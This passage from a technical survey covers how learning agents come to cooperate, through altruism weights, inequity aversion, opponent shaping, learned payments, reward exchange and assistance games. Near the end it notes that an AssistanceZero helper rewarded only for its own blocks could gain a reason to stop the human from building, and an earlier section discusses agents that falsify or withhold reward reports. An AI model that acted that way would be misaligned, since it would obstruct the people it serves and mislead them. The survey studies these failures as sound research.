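For some games, including a version of the tragedy of the commons, the selfishness level is infinite. But the selfishness level measures how much concern for others the exact optimum requires, and agents may get close to that optimum with much less. One of these games is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. At the output that maximises joint profit, a firm can noticeably raise its own profit by producing slightly more, while joint profit hardly falls, so a firm with any λ below 1 still has an incentive to produce more. Yet in a simple version with two firms, no production costs and a price that falls linearly with total output, selfish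 firms earn 89% of the maximum joint profit and firms with a λ of 0.5 earn 98%.

### Why concern helps in stag hunts

Any stag hunt has a selfishness level of 0 because the best outcome is already an equilibrium, but selfish learners often fail to reach it. Suppose two hunters receive 4 each if they hunt a stag together. A hunter who hunts the stag alone receives 0, and one who hunts a hare receives 3 whatever the other does. A selfish hunter should choose the stag only if the probability that its partner will do the same is at least 0.75.

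Concern for the partner lowers this figure. If the partner hunts the stag, joining in gains the hunter 1 and the partner 4. If the partner hunts a hare, choosing the stag loses the hunter 3 and makes no difference to the partner. Hunting the stag is therefore worthwhile if p(1 + 4λ) is at least 3(1 − p), or

p ≥ 3 / (4(1 + λ))

The required belief is 0.75 at λ = 0, 0.5 at λ = 0.5 and 0.375 at λ = 1.

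This matters because beliefs reinforce themselves. If both hunters start above their thresholds, both hunt the stag, see the other do so and become more confident. If both start below, they end up hunting hares. The following table shows how often they start on the same side if their initial beliefs are random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If they start on opposite sides, the outcome depends on how quickly each one learns.

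| | Both start above their thresholds | Both start below |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 6% | 56% |
| One has λ = 1 | 16% | 28% |
| Both have λ = 1 | 39% | 14% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, proved that the set of starting beliefs that lead to the stag grows as either player becomes more concerned about the other. They also proved that enough concern in just one player leads both to hunt the stag from almost any starting point. In the example with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, that player must be purely altruistic, since the required belief reaches zero only at w = 1. But even a smaller weight can increase the agent's own reward, because its partner learns to hunt the stag too.

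The experiments used agents with a λ of either 0 or 1. In two-player games with a simple payoff table, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. In groups of five where four agents each played only with a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone would cooperate, but a single prosocial agent had little influence when all five played with one another.

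Prosocial agents also coordinated poorly on the best outcome in the five-player weak-link game, even when all five were prosocial. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and loses 1 for every unit of it, while everyone's payoff also depends on the lowest effort in the group. If everyone is at effort 2, an agent that moves to 3 loses 1 and benefits nobody, so no value of λ makes the move worthwhile.

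Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs of agents on small grids. In one game, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both agents 2. A single prosocial agent helped, because once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In another game, a stag chases the nearest agent. The agents gain 5 points each if they step on it together, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. A single prosocial agent made little difference in this game, because the agent being chased usually ran into the stag alone while exploring at random and learned to avoid it.

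These results are early, and Peysakhovich and Lerer cautiously recommend keeping the weight w at or below 0.5, so that an agent lowers its own reward only when the total rises. They note that adding others' rewards makes an agent's learning signal noisier when its actions barely affect the other agents. An agent also does better by being selfish with a partner that cannot learn to hunt the stag, and in a social dilemma a partner may exploit an agent that gives weight to others' rewards.

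### Measuring the threshold in learning agents

Games with many steps have too many strategies to list, so researchers estimate the threshold by training. Roesch and colleagues propose a definition for two players in which a game's selfishness level is the highest level found in any of its critical states. A single state that allows gross exploitation can therefore determine the level of the whole game. In their experiments with Clean Up and Harvest, a similar game about restraint, the level was too complicated to compute, so they set α by hand. The total reward improved noticeably at α = 100. This is equivalent to λ = 0.99, which is practically a team reward, so the result is of little use for estimating the minimum weight that cooperation needs.

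*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* directly measures the minimum weight that cooperation needs. It builds on a metric that Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) developed for simpler games. Each agent keeps a proportion s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In a group of n agents, the weight on each other agent's reward relative to the agent's own is λ = (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). The researchers first trained selfish agents, starting with one and adding more until there were seven. In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four selfish agents did well, but larger groups ate everything. The researchers then raised λ in steps to find when the trained agents would stop acting selfishly. The table shows the average total reward over five runs for values of λ near that threshold.

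| λ towards each other agent | Proportion of own reward kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The estimated threshold is the smallest λ whose total is not statistically worse than the best total. It is 0.4 in Commons Harvest and 0.5 in Clean Up. The jump in Commons Harvest is clear, but in Clean Up the choice between 0.4 and 0.5 is close, and more runs could change it.

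Raising λ beyond the threshold did not increase the total in either game. Among new groups that had never learned to be selfish, those with λ at the threshold again did better than those with λ = 1, probably because an agent rewarded equally for everyone's success has trouble telling which of its own actions helped. The new groups also learned to cooperate with λ slightly below the threshold, but more slowly. The thresholds therefore measure how much weight on others' rewards a selfish group needs to start cooperating, which may be more than a group needs if it has never been selfish.

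The same method showed that one game, Externality Mushrooms, was not really a dilemma. Five agents can eat red mushrooms, which give the eater a reward of 1, or green ones, which give a reward of 2 divided among everyone. Sharing rewards did not improve the total. Eating a green mushroom makes more green ones grow, which the others later eat, so even a selfish agent does better with green in the long run. Agents trained in a full group from the start did not learn this and ate red mushrooms, which looked selfish but lowered their own long-run reward.

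### Caring about inequality

Most of the early work on larger games did not use a constant λ. Hughes and colleagues, whose 2018 paper introduced Clean Up, used inequity aversion:

r_own − a · (how far others are ahead) − b · (how far the agent is ahead)

Both gaps are averages over all the other agents. With two players, inequity aversion is equivalent to a λ of b/(1 − b) when the agent is ahead and −a/(1 + a) when it is behind. The negative λ means that an agent that is behind prefers the other to earn less. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an inequity-averse player cooperates with a cooperator if b exceeds 0.4, which is again a λ of 2/3. It never cooperates with a defector, because that would leave it 5 behind. Inequity aversion can therefore turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperation is the best reply only to a cooperator.

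The best settings that Hughes and colleagues found were a = 5 and b = 0.05. The effect of b is larger than it looks, because in games with many steps the agents compare running totals, in which each reward counts repeatedly.

In groups of five, the two penalties worked in different games. Aversion to being ahead, which resembles guilt, increased cleaning and total reward in Clean Up, provided that enough agents had it. Aversion to being behind, which resembles envy, did not help there. In Harvest, envy worked much better than guilt, even when only one of the five agents had it, because the envious agent fined those who took too much. Hughes and colleagues argue that both penalties act as an early warning. For example, an agent that eats too many apples gets ahead of the others long before the apples run out.

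In more recent experiments by Mohamed and colleagues, inequity-averse agents with access to true rewards did far worse than selfish ones in Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, a strong penalty for being ahead stopped the inequity-averse agents from eating at all.

*Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) uses social value orientation, which psychologists express as an angle describing how rewards are divided between an agent and the others. The angle is 0° if the agent gets everything, 45° if the others get as much on average as it does, and 90° if they get everything. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to how far the actual angle is from the target. This can't be converted to λ, because the angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards. For example, an agent with a target of 45° loses no reward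 whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In some populations every agent had the same target, while in others the targets varied around an average. The table shows the average total reward.

| Targets | Average target | HarvestPatch | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0° | 588 | −10 |
| | 45° | 666 | 1 |
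| | 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 | 0 |
| | 30° | 659 | 2 |
| | 45° | 764 | 6 |
| | 60° | 861 | 319 |
| | 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

In Clean Up, a preference for equal rewards (a target of 45°) achieved nothing on its own, and only populations with targets well above 45° cleaned the river effectively. The best result came from a mixed population with an average target of 75°. McKee and colleagues report no uniform population at 75°, so the high average, rather than diversity, may explain this result. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixed populations did slightly better than uniform ones, but the difference was small compared with the variation between populations.

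Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in one formula. Using w for the share on the other agent, their objective for two agents is

[(1 − w) · R_own^ρ + w · R_other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is each agent's future return, so the formula takes future rewards into account, as some of Mohamed and colleagues' agents do. At ρ = 1 the formula is the ordinary mixed objective, with no concern for inequality, although the paper describes ρ = 0 as that value. Lower values of ρ give more weight to whichever agent has the lower return. In Clean Up, the researchers used w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, λ is 2.3 if both agents have the same return, about 7 if the other agent has a quarter as much, and about 0.8 if it has four times as much.

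The experiments used pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where the cleaning beam fails half the time, with ten runs for each method.

| Learner | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Total reward per step | Equality of rewards (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 9 | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Shared team reward | 0 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| Inequity-averse | 2 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

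With a team reward, both agents' apples counted equally toward each agent's reward (equivalent to λ = 1), but one agent still did all the cleaning while the other took nearly all the apples. The combined method did better. In further tests of its parts, increasing w led to more cleaning, while reducing ρ left the amount of cleaning about the same but divided the work and the apples more evenly. In Harvest, the combined method also collected the most apples, a total of 0.72 per step compared with 0.58 for the team reward, but the researchers ran each method with only one random seed.

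Wei and colleagues tuned both w and ρ for each game, so their results show what good settings can achieve but not how to find them. They compared their method only with older learners, and all their agents were identical. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) addresses incentives of this kind in games where agents differ.

### When more concern makes the group worse off

Concern for others can create a bad equilibrium that selfish agents would avoid. Suppose two drivers each live near a different road, and each can detour to the other's road. A road takes as many minutes to drive as there are cars on it, and the detour adds 1.5 minutes.

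| Choices | Driver 1's time | Driver 2's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own road | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both make the detour | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Only driver 2 makes the detour | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

If both are making the detour, driver 1 can save half a minute by returning to its own road, but this delays driver 2, who is using that road, by a minute. A selfish driver returns anyway. Driver 2 then does the same, and both reach the best outcome. If both drivers have a λ above 0.5, neither returns, and they keep spending two and a half times as long on the road as necessary. At λ = 1 both drivers want to minimise their total travel time, but neither can reduce it alone.

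This is a congestion game, in which players choose among facilities that become slower as more players use them. Apt and Schäfer cite a proof that when delays grow linearly, as they do here, no equilibrium between selfish players is more than 2.5 times as bad as the optimum. But when drivers care equally about their own and each other's delays (λ = 1) and the detour is just under 2 minutes, both taking the detour is an equilibrium almost three times as bad as the optimum. Two purely altruistic drivers would never leave the detour, however long it was.

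Concern can also improve the best equilibrium of such games. Apt and Schäfer report a bound from other researchers that converts to 2/(1 + λ). The best equilibrium is therefore at most twice as bad as the optimum when players are selfish (λ = 0), and it matches the optimum at λ = 1. Whether concern helps thus depends on which equilibrium the players reach, and learning doesn't guarantee that they reach the best one.

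Papers define the weight on others' rewards differently, so their values can't be compared directly. In Chen and Kempe's 2008 model, each player's objective is 1 − β times its own cost plus β/n times the total cost for all n players. In a group of ten, a β of 0.5 gives a λ of only about 0.09, which is far from equal concern. Caragiannis and colleagues' 2010 model of altruism uses w, but with more than two players it applies w to the sum of the others' costs.

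Driving simulations also suggest that agents can put too much weight on others' rewards. Toghi, Valiente and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers*, trained autonomous cars to let another car merge onto a highway. The reward had separate weights for the car itself, other autonomous cars and human-driven vehicles. When the autonomous cars were selfish, a human driver usually failed to merge. When they also gave weight to both other groups, most attempts succeeded. A moderately sympathetic car slowed the traffic behind it to open a gap, then sped up and passed the merging car. A strongly sympathetic one kept blocking the traffic behind it and gave up more of its own progress. Traffic as a whole did best with weights between the extremes. This is an older result from a single scenario, and tuning the reward weights and networks took about 4,650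 GPU-hours.

### High totals and unequal shares

These thresholds all concern total reward, which can be high even when some agents get nothing. McKee and colleagues found that populations in which every agent had a target of 90° earned high totals in both games, but a small proportion of agents received most of the reward. When Wei and colleagues raised w to extreme values, equality of rewards and the sharing of work collapsed. If every agent's objective is satisfied when others get the apples, nothing in those objectives prevents a few agents from taking them all.

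The same λ can also lead to very different shares depending on whether agents exchange rewards or only include one another's rewards in their objectives. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, seven agents trained with reward exchange in Clean Up, and one of them cleaned the river full time and ate no apples. At λ = 0.5, each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the others. If the other six divided the 4,613 apples equally, the cleaner would receive about 577 and the others about 673 each. With a mixed objective and the same λ, the cleaner would have the same incentive to clean but would receive nothing, while the others would keep about 769 each.

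## How far can self-interested learners get without caring about others?

Self-interested agents (λ = 0) can also cooperate, provided that helping others eventually increases their own reward. Unlike a mixed objective, self-interested learning doesn't require anyone to choose λ or estimate what other agents want, because the environment supplies the reward. A mixed objective also depends on the relative scale of the agents' rewards, but a self-interested learner need not be affected by scale. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that a learner that standardises its returns learns in exactly the same way if all its rewards become ten times larger.

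A self-interested learner also cannot be exploited for caring about a hostile partner. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, trained agents to divide items that one agent valued more than the other. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards (λ = 1) did well with each other, but they never learned to retaliate and were exploited by self-interested learners. However, two self-interested learners did badly together because each claimed as much of everything as it could.

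### Why self-interested learners defect

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) studied this problem in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player receives −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator −3. Cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so cooperation in a single round requires a λ above 0.5.

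When the game repeats, selfish players can also sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Against a tit-for-tat partner with γ = 0.96, a player that always cooperates averages −1 per round, while one that always defects averages −1.92.

Independent learners rarely find this solution. Each one changes its policy to increase its own return as if the other's policy were fixed. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability p after the learner cooperates and q after it defects. Cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2(p − q), which is worthwhile after discounting only if p − q exceeds 0.52. Agents that start with random policies are on average no more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection, so both learn to defect. Neither has an incentive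 to make its own cooperation depend more on its partner's, because it ignores how this would change what its partner learns. In 50 training runs, independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost as bad as constant defection.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that independent training also drove language models towards greedy strategies in every social dilemma tested.

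### Shaping what the other agent learns

Foerster and colleagues' solution, LOLA, was the first method for what researchers now call opponent shaping. A LOLA agent chooses its policy according to how well it will do after its partner's next learning step. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two policies, agent 1 maximises

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · (the gradient of V₂ with respect to θ₂)

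Here V₁ and V₂ are the agents' own expected returns, and η is the size of agent 2's learning step. For small steps, this adds one term to agent 1's usual update. The term multiplies how much agent 1 benefits from a change in agent 2's policy by how agent 1's policy affects the direction in which agent 2 learns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agent 1 benefits if agent 2 learns to cooperate, and a larger gap between agent 1's p and q makes that more likely. A LOLA agent therefore widens the gap, which moves its policy towards tit-for-tat.

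| Pair | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an independent learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA and an agent that assumes its partner uses LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

A learner does better by switching to LOLA, whichever of the two methods its partner uses. If an agent tries to outsmart a LOLA agent by anticipating how it will try to shape their learning, both do worse than two ordinary LOLA agents.

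Foerster and colleagues also tested LOLA in a two-player Coin Game. An agent earns 1 for any coin, but its partner loses 2 if the coin is the partner's colour. Independent learners took coins regardless of colour, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. When LOLA agents had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour, the figure fell to about 60%.

LOLA puts no weight on agent 2's reward, but it still needs that reward to compute V₂, agent 2's expected return. Even the version that estimates agent 2's policy uses agent 2's true rewards. Shaping therefore still requires an estimate of agent 2's reward when that reward is hidden. If the estimate is wrong, the agent mispredicts how its partner will learn, whereas an agent that puts weight on its partner's reward could make a sacrifice that helps nobody.

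LOLA also assumes that its partner is an independent learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA can also push agents away from stable outcomes. *LOQA* (2024) describes several attempts to fix these problems. Its own method assumes that the partner favours actions with high Q-values, instead of simulating a learning step.

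Duque and colleagues simplified this approach further. Their method, Advantage Alignment, uses the advantage of an action, which is its Q-value minus the value of the state, or how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour. Ordinary learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage A₁. Advantage Alignment replaces A₁ with

A₁ + βγ · (discounted sum of agent 1's earlier advantages) · A₂

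A₂ is the other agent's advantage at the same step, and β is a constant. Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent agents also add the others' scores to their own, but with a constant weight, whereas here the weight depends on how the interaction has gone for agent 1. With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the weight is 0.46 if agent 1's last two advantages were both 1, and −0.46 if they were both −1. Agent 1 therefore acts like a helper after being treated well and like a hostile agent after being treated badly, although the formula comes from maximising its own return. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it learned something close to tit-for-tat.

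Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment in a version of Commons Harvest, with five copies of the trained agent and two exploiters. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and a selfish baseline scores 1, it averaged 1.63. The other methods, including training on summed rewards, scored at most 0.94. The result comes from the best of ten training runs, so it doesn't show how reliably the method works.

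Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's rewards to calculate A₂. In the bargaining game, the researchers made every agent's valuations public to keep the comparison fair. They also prove that the extra term is zero at any equilibrium, so it can't disrupt a stable outcome. But constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the term doesn't push agents to leave it.

Researchers have begun to apply shaping to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* uses Advantage Alignment to train models that cooperate but resist exploitation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests shaping in simple repeated games against opponents with different initial tendencies.

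### Cooperation from training with varied partners

Agents may not need a special learning rule to shape one another. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained self-interested agents in the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 added to every payoff. Each agent had a neural network with a memory of the whole 100-round game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against partners with fixed, randomly chosen strategies, without being told which kind of partner it had.

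The learners came to cooperate with each other. They defected if they trained only with other learners, and also if they knew from the start who their partner was. Weis and colleagues explain this result with a series of experiments:

- An agent trained against many fixed strategies learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
- This made it vulnerable to extortion. A new agent trained against a frozen copy learned to reward its cooperation just enough to keep it cooperating, while taking a larger share. With one learning algorithm the extorting agent earned about 0.9 per round, and with another about 1.25, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.
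- When two extorting agents trained together, each put pressure on the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative.

An agent that already knows its partner's strategy doesn't need to adapt during the game, so its partner can't influence it in this way. This explains why revealing the partner's identity led to defection.

The method is attractive because each agent uses only its own observations, actions and rewards. However, the evidence comes from one simple game, and with the second algorithm some pairs of extorting agents went back to defecting. The learners also often defected against fixed partners whose strategies didn't resemble tit-for-tat. They cooperate with partners that make defection less rewarding than cooperation, which is much narrower than caring about others.

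### Paying others to cooperate

A self-interested agent can also reward others for helping it. In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), the method that Yang and colleagues tested in Escape Room, each agent has a second neural network that gives each of the others a reward based on what they do. The recipients add this to their own reward and learn as usual.

In the two-agent version of Escape Room, a single agent can open the door by pulling the lever. If the other agent pays it 2 for doing so, the agent at the lever ends up 1 ahead and the agent at the door 8 ahead. Ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty discovering this, because a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, usually several episodes later. LIO therefore proceeds as follows:

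1. The agents play an episode, including payments.
2. The recipients update their policies.
3. The agents play again with the new policies.
4. Each giver adjusts its payments to increase its own return in the second episode, minus a cost for what it paid in the first.

In Foerster and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can make cooperation the better choice for its partner by giving it over 1 more reward for cooperating than for defecting. The agent gains 2 from its partner's cooperation, so transferring between 1 and 2 leaves both better off. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in this game if they can calculate the effects of the rewards they give exactly. In experiments, LIO consistently found the best outcome in Escape Room and a nearly optimal division of labour in Clean Up.

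LIO doesn't subtract the rewards an agent gives to others from the reward its own policy learns from. Giving is penalised only when the agent learns how much to give, so the rewards it gives are partly new reward instead of a transfer. The agent also has to observe or estimate the recipient's observations, actions and rewards to predict how giving a reward will affect the recipient's learning. Yang and colleagues argue that this information is available wherever it makes sense to give rewards to others.

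Payments can also stop working when the scale of the rewards changes. If every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma tripled, a player would lose 3 by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues set LIO's maximum payment in this game to 3, so it could not make up for a larger loss. Their own method, DRIVE, therefore calculates payments from the agents' current rewards. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The sender then adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward, and each neighbour reduces its own reward by the lowest difference it has calculated.

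If one agent keeps defecting while its partner keeps cooperating, the defector earns 0 and the cooperator averages −3. The cooperator sends back −3, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection keep their original payoffs, so cooperation is always the better choice.

These are exactly the payoffs that two altruistic agents (w = 1) would act on, so DRIVE produces cooperation in much the same way as a mixed objective. The main difference is that DRIVE's agents report their rewards to each other instead of inferring them.

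Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LIO and with MATE, an older method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. They ran each method 20 times in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in the Coin Game with two and four agents, and in Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE produced the most cooperation in the larger games. When the rewards changed during training, for example by gradually increasing to five times their original size, DRIVE was almost unaffected, but agents using MATE cooperated much less in nearly every test and sometimes did worse than independent learners. This fits the theory, because MATE's tokens must be worth at least 1 in the original Prisoner's Dilemma and at least 5 once the payoffs are five times larger. LIO maintained its level of cooperation only in the four-agent Coin Game.

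These tests always changed every agent's rewards by the same factor. DRIVE compares agents' rewards directly, so it would go wrong if only one agent's rewards became ten times larger. It also relies on agents communicating honestly. With two agents, a defector that doesn't report its reward keeps the highest payoff. Altmann and colleagues argue that such an agent loses the benefits of reciprocity, but a self-interested agent with a cooperative partner would still gain by staying silent. In a larger group, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise a defector if the defector reports its own reward. A neighbour can also send a false reply and penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong.

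### Gifts that nobody sees

Self-interested agents can fail to cooperate even when cooperation is in their own interest. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) designed a task in which two agents each have a locked door but share a single key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and each earns another 1 once both doors are open. To earn that second reward, the first agent to use the key must drop it for the other. Each agent sees only the nine squares around it, and an agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner has already used it.

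The first agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it and can gain a reward of 1, so it has a reason to drop the key even if it doesn't care about its partner. Yet all nine learning methods that Malenfant and Richards tested ended up opening both doors less often than agents that moved at random. Agents trained with some of the methods still learned to open their own doors. Those trained with four methods designed for teams, COMA, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN, almost stopped dropping the key and did badly even on their individual doors. Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help.

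Policy-gradient agents, which directly make actions more likely when good results follow, opened both doors much more often than random agents once each was told what it had just done. Remembering that they had dropped the key let them connect that action to the later reward. COMA and QMIX still failed with the same information, as did MAPPO, another method for groups of agents.

The successful agents' results varied greatly during training. The value of dropping the key depends on whether the partner has learned to use it, and the partner's policy keeps changing. Malenfant and Richards therefore derived a correction that accounts for how the shared reward changes as the partner learns, similar to the extra term in LOLA. They also tested a version called self-correction, in which each agent uses its own policy in place of its partner's, which is reasonable here because both agents have the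 same best policy.

With enough training, the policy-gradient agents reached fairly high success rates with or without a correction, but self-correction made their progress much steadier. Two versions of LOLA reached similar typical success rates but were less stable. Self-correction doesn't require access to the partner's policy, but the agent must know in advance which part of its reward is individual and which is shared.

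A mixed objective wouldn't necessarily solve this problem. With λ = 1, a successful gift would be worth 2.5 to the giver instead of 1, because the giver would also count its partner's 1.5. But an agent that can't connect the gift to the result would still have trouble learning to give.

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What the agent needs to know | Who gives up reward | Main ways it fails |
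|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed objective | The others' rewards, or estimates on a comparable scale | The agent that cares | It misjudges what others want, or others exploit it |
| Opponent shaping (LOLA, Advantage Alignment) | The others' rewards and how they learn or choose actions | The shaping agent at first, in return for later gains | The partner doesn't respond as expected |
| Training with varied partners | Only its own experience, but training needs many kinds of partner | Partners that don't retaliate | Training can fall back into defection |
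| Learned payments (LIO) | The others' observations, actions and rewards | The agent that pays | The payments are too small, or nobody can make them |
| Exchanged reward reports (DRIVE) | Honest reports of neighbours' rewards | The agent that has done better | Agents withhold or falsify reports |

Most of the self-interested methods need as much information about the others' rewards as a mixed objective does, and sometimes more, but training with varied partners needs less.

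The methods also differ in whom they help. In the door example, a self-interested A will open the door if B gives it a reward greater than the 1 it loses, or if opening it leads B to do something later that is worth more than 1 to A. If B can't reward A and will never affect it again, A leaves the door shut. An agent that cared enough about B and estimated B's gain correctly would still open it.

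## When should an agent pursue only another agent's reward?

An altruistic agent (w = 1) makes sense for a machine built to help one person, whether the machine is a household robot or a coding assistant. If the machine uses electricity or the person's time, its designer can count that as a loss to the person. The design works less well when the machine has to look after itself or when its actions affect other people.

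With the weight fixed at w = 1, the remaining choice is how the helper decides what would be good for the other agent. It can try to learn the other agent's reward, or keep that agent's options open without learning what it wants.

### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a formal model that most researchers now call an assistance game. It is a Markov game between a human and a robot, who both receive the same reward at every step:

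R(s, a_human, a_robot; θ)

Here θ stands for whatever determines the human's preferences. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and learns more from what the human does. The robot's goal is always to increase the human's reward, not to adopt the human's desires. For example, a robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should help that person get coffee, not want coffee itself.

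The shared reward gives the robot a reason to learn and the human a reason to teach. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning leaves out the teaching because it assumes that people act as if nobody were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why teaching matters with an example in which a robot helps a human make paperclips and staples. The human makes two items, in any mixture, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

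Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that understands the signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more. When both play as well as possible, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. At the lower limit, making only staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ) = 51, the same as the balanced choice.

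This works only if the robot expects to be taught. As *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) emphasises, what the robot should conclude from the human's action depends on their whole policy, including what they would have done with a different θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 random reward functions. The robot lost less reward when the human's demonstration visited several valuable places than when the human went straight to the best one. It also learned more if it expected the human to be slightly inconsistent, because many reward functions share the same optimal path.

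### When to ask and when to act

Watching is not the only way to learn, since a helper can also ask. Suppose a correct act gives the person 10 and a wrong one −10. Asking takes up time worth 1 but always reveals the right answer, so it leads to 10 − 1 = 9. If the helper's best guess is right with probability p, acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

The helper should therefore ask whenever p is below 0.95.

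| Probability that the guess is right | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9 |

The cut-off is high because a wrong act gives a reward of −10. If it gave 0 instead, the helper should ask only when its probability p of being right is below 0.9. If the person could correct a mistake at a total loss of 2, a wrong first attempt would still lead to a reward of 8, so acting would be worth 8 + 2p and the helper should ask only when p is below 0.5. An overconfident helper asks too rarely. If it is right 70% of the time but believes it is right 97% of the time, it acts without asking, and the person gets 4 on average instead of 9.

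*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this calculation to assistants built on language models. Its method, REVOIR, keeps a short, weighted list of what the user might mean. It simulates the answers to possible questions and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the bother to the user. In a test with household tasks, such as cooking for someone with unstated preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

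In a test with ambiguous questions, users could correct wrong answers in one version but not in the other. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer clarifications in total, as expected from the arithmetic, whereas the other methods needed more. Ordinary reasoning models tended to seek fewer clarifications when set to reason for longer. Language models played the users in all these tests, so how well REVOIR works with real people is still unknown. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that a question of little value in itself can be worth asking because it leads to a better one.

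### AssistanceZero

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with very few possible goals, usually about ten. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a helper for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. A human builds a house in Minecraft, on an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, from a blueprint that the helper can't see. Both receive a reward of 1 for each correct placement or removal of a block, and −1 for each incorrect one.

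A helper trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, learned to do almost nothing, because it didn't know the blueprint and got most of its early blocks wrong. It did slightly better when the researchers rewarded it only for its own blocks. But a helper rewarded this way is no longer altruistic, since it gains nothing from the human's own success. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the helper has a reason to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

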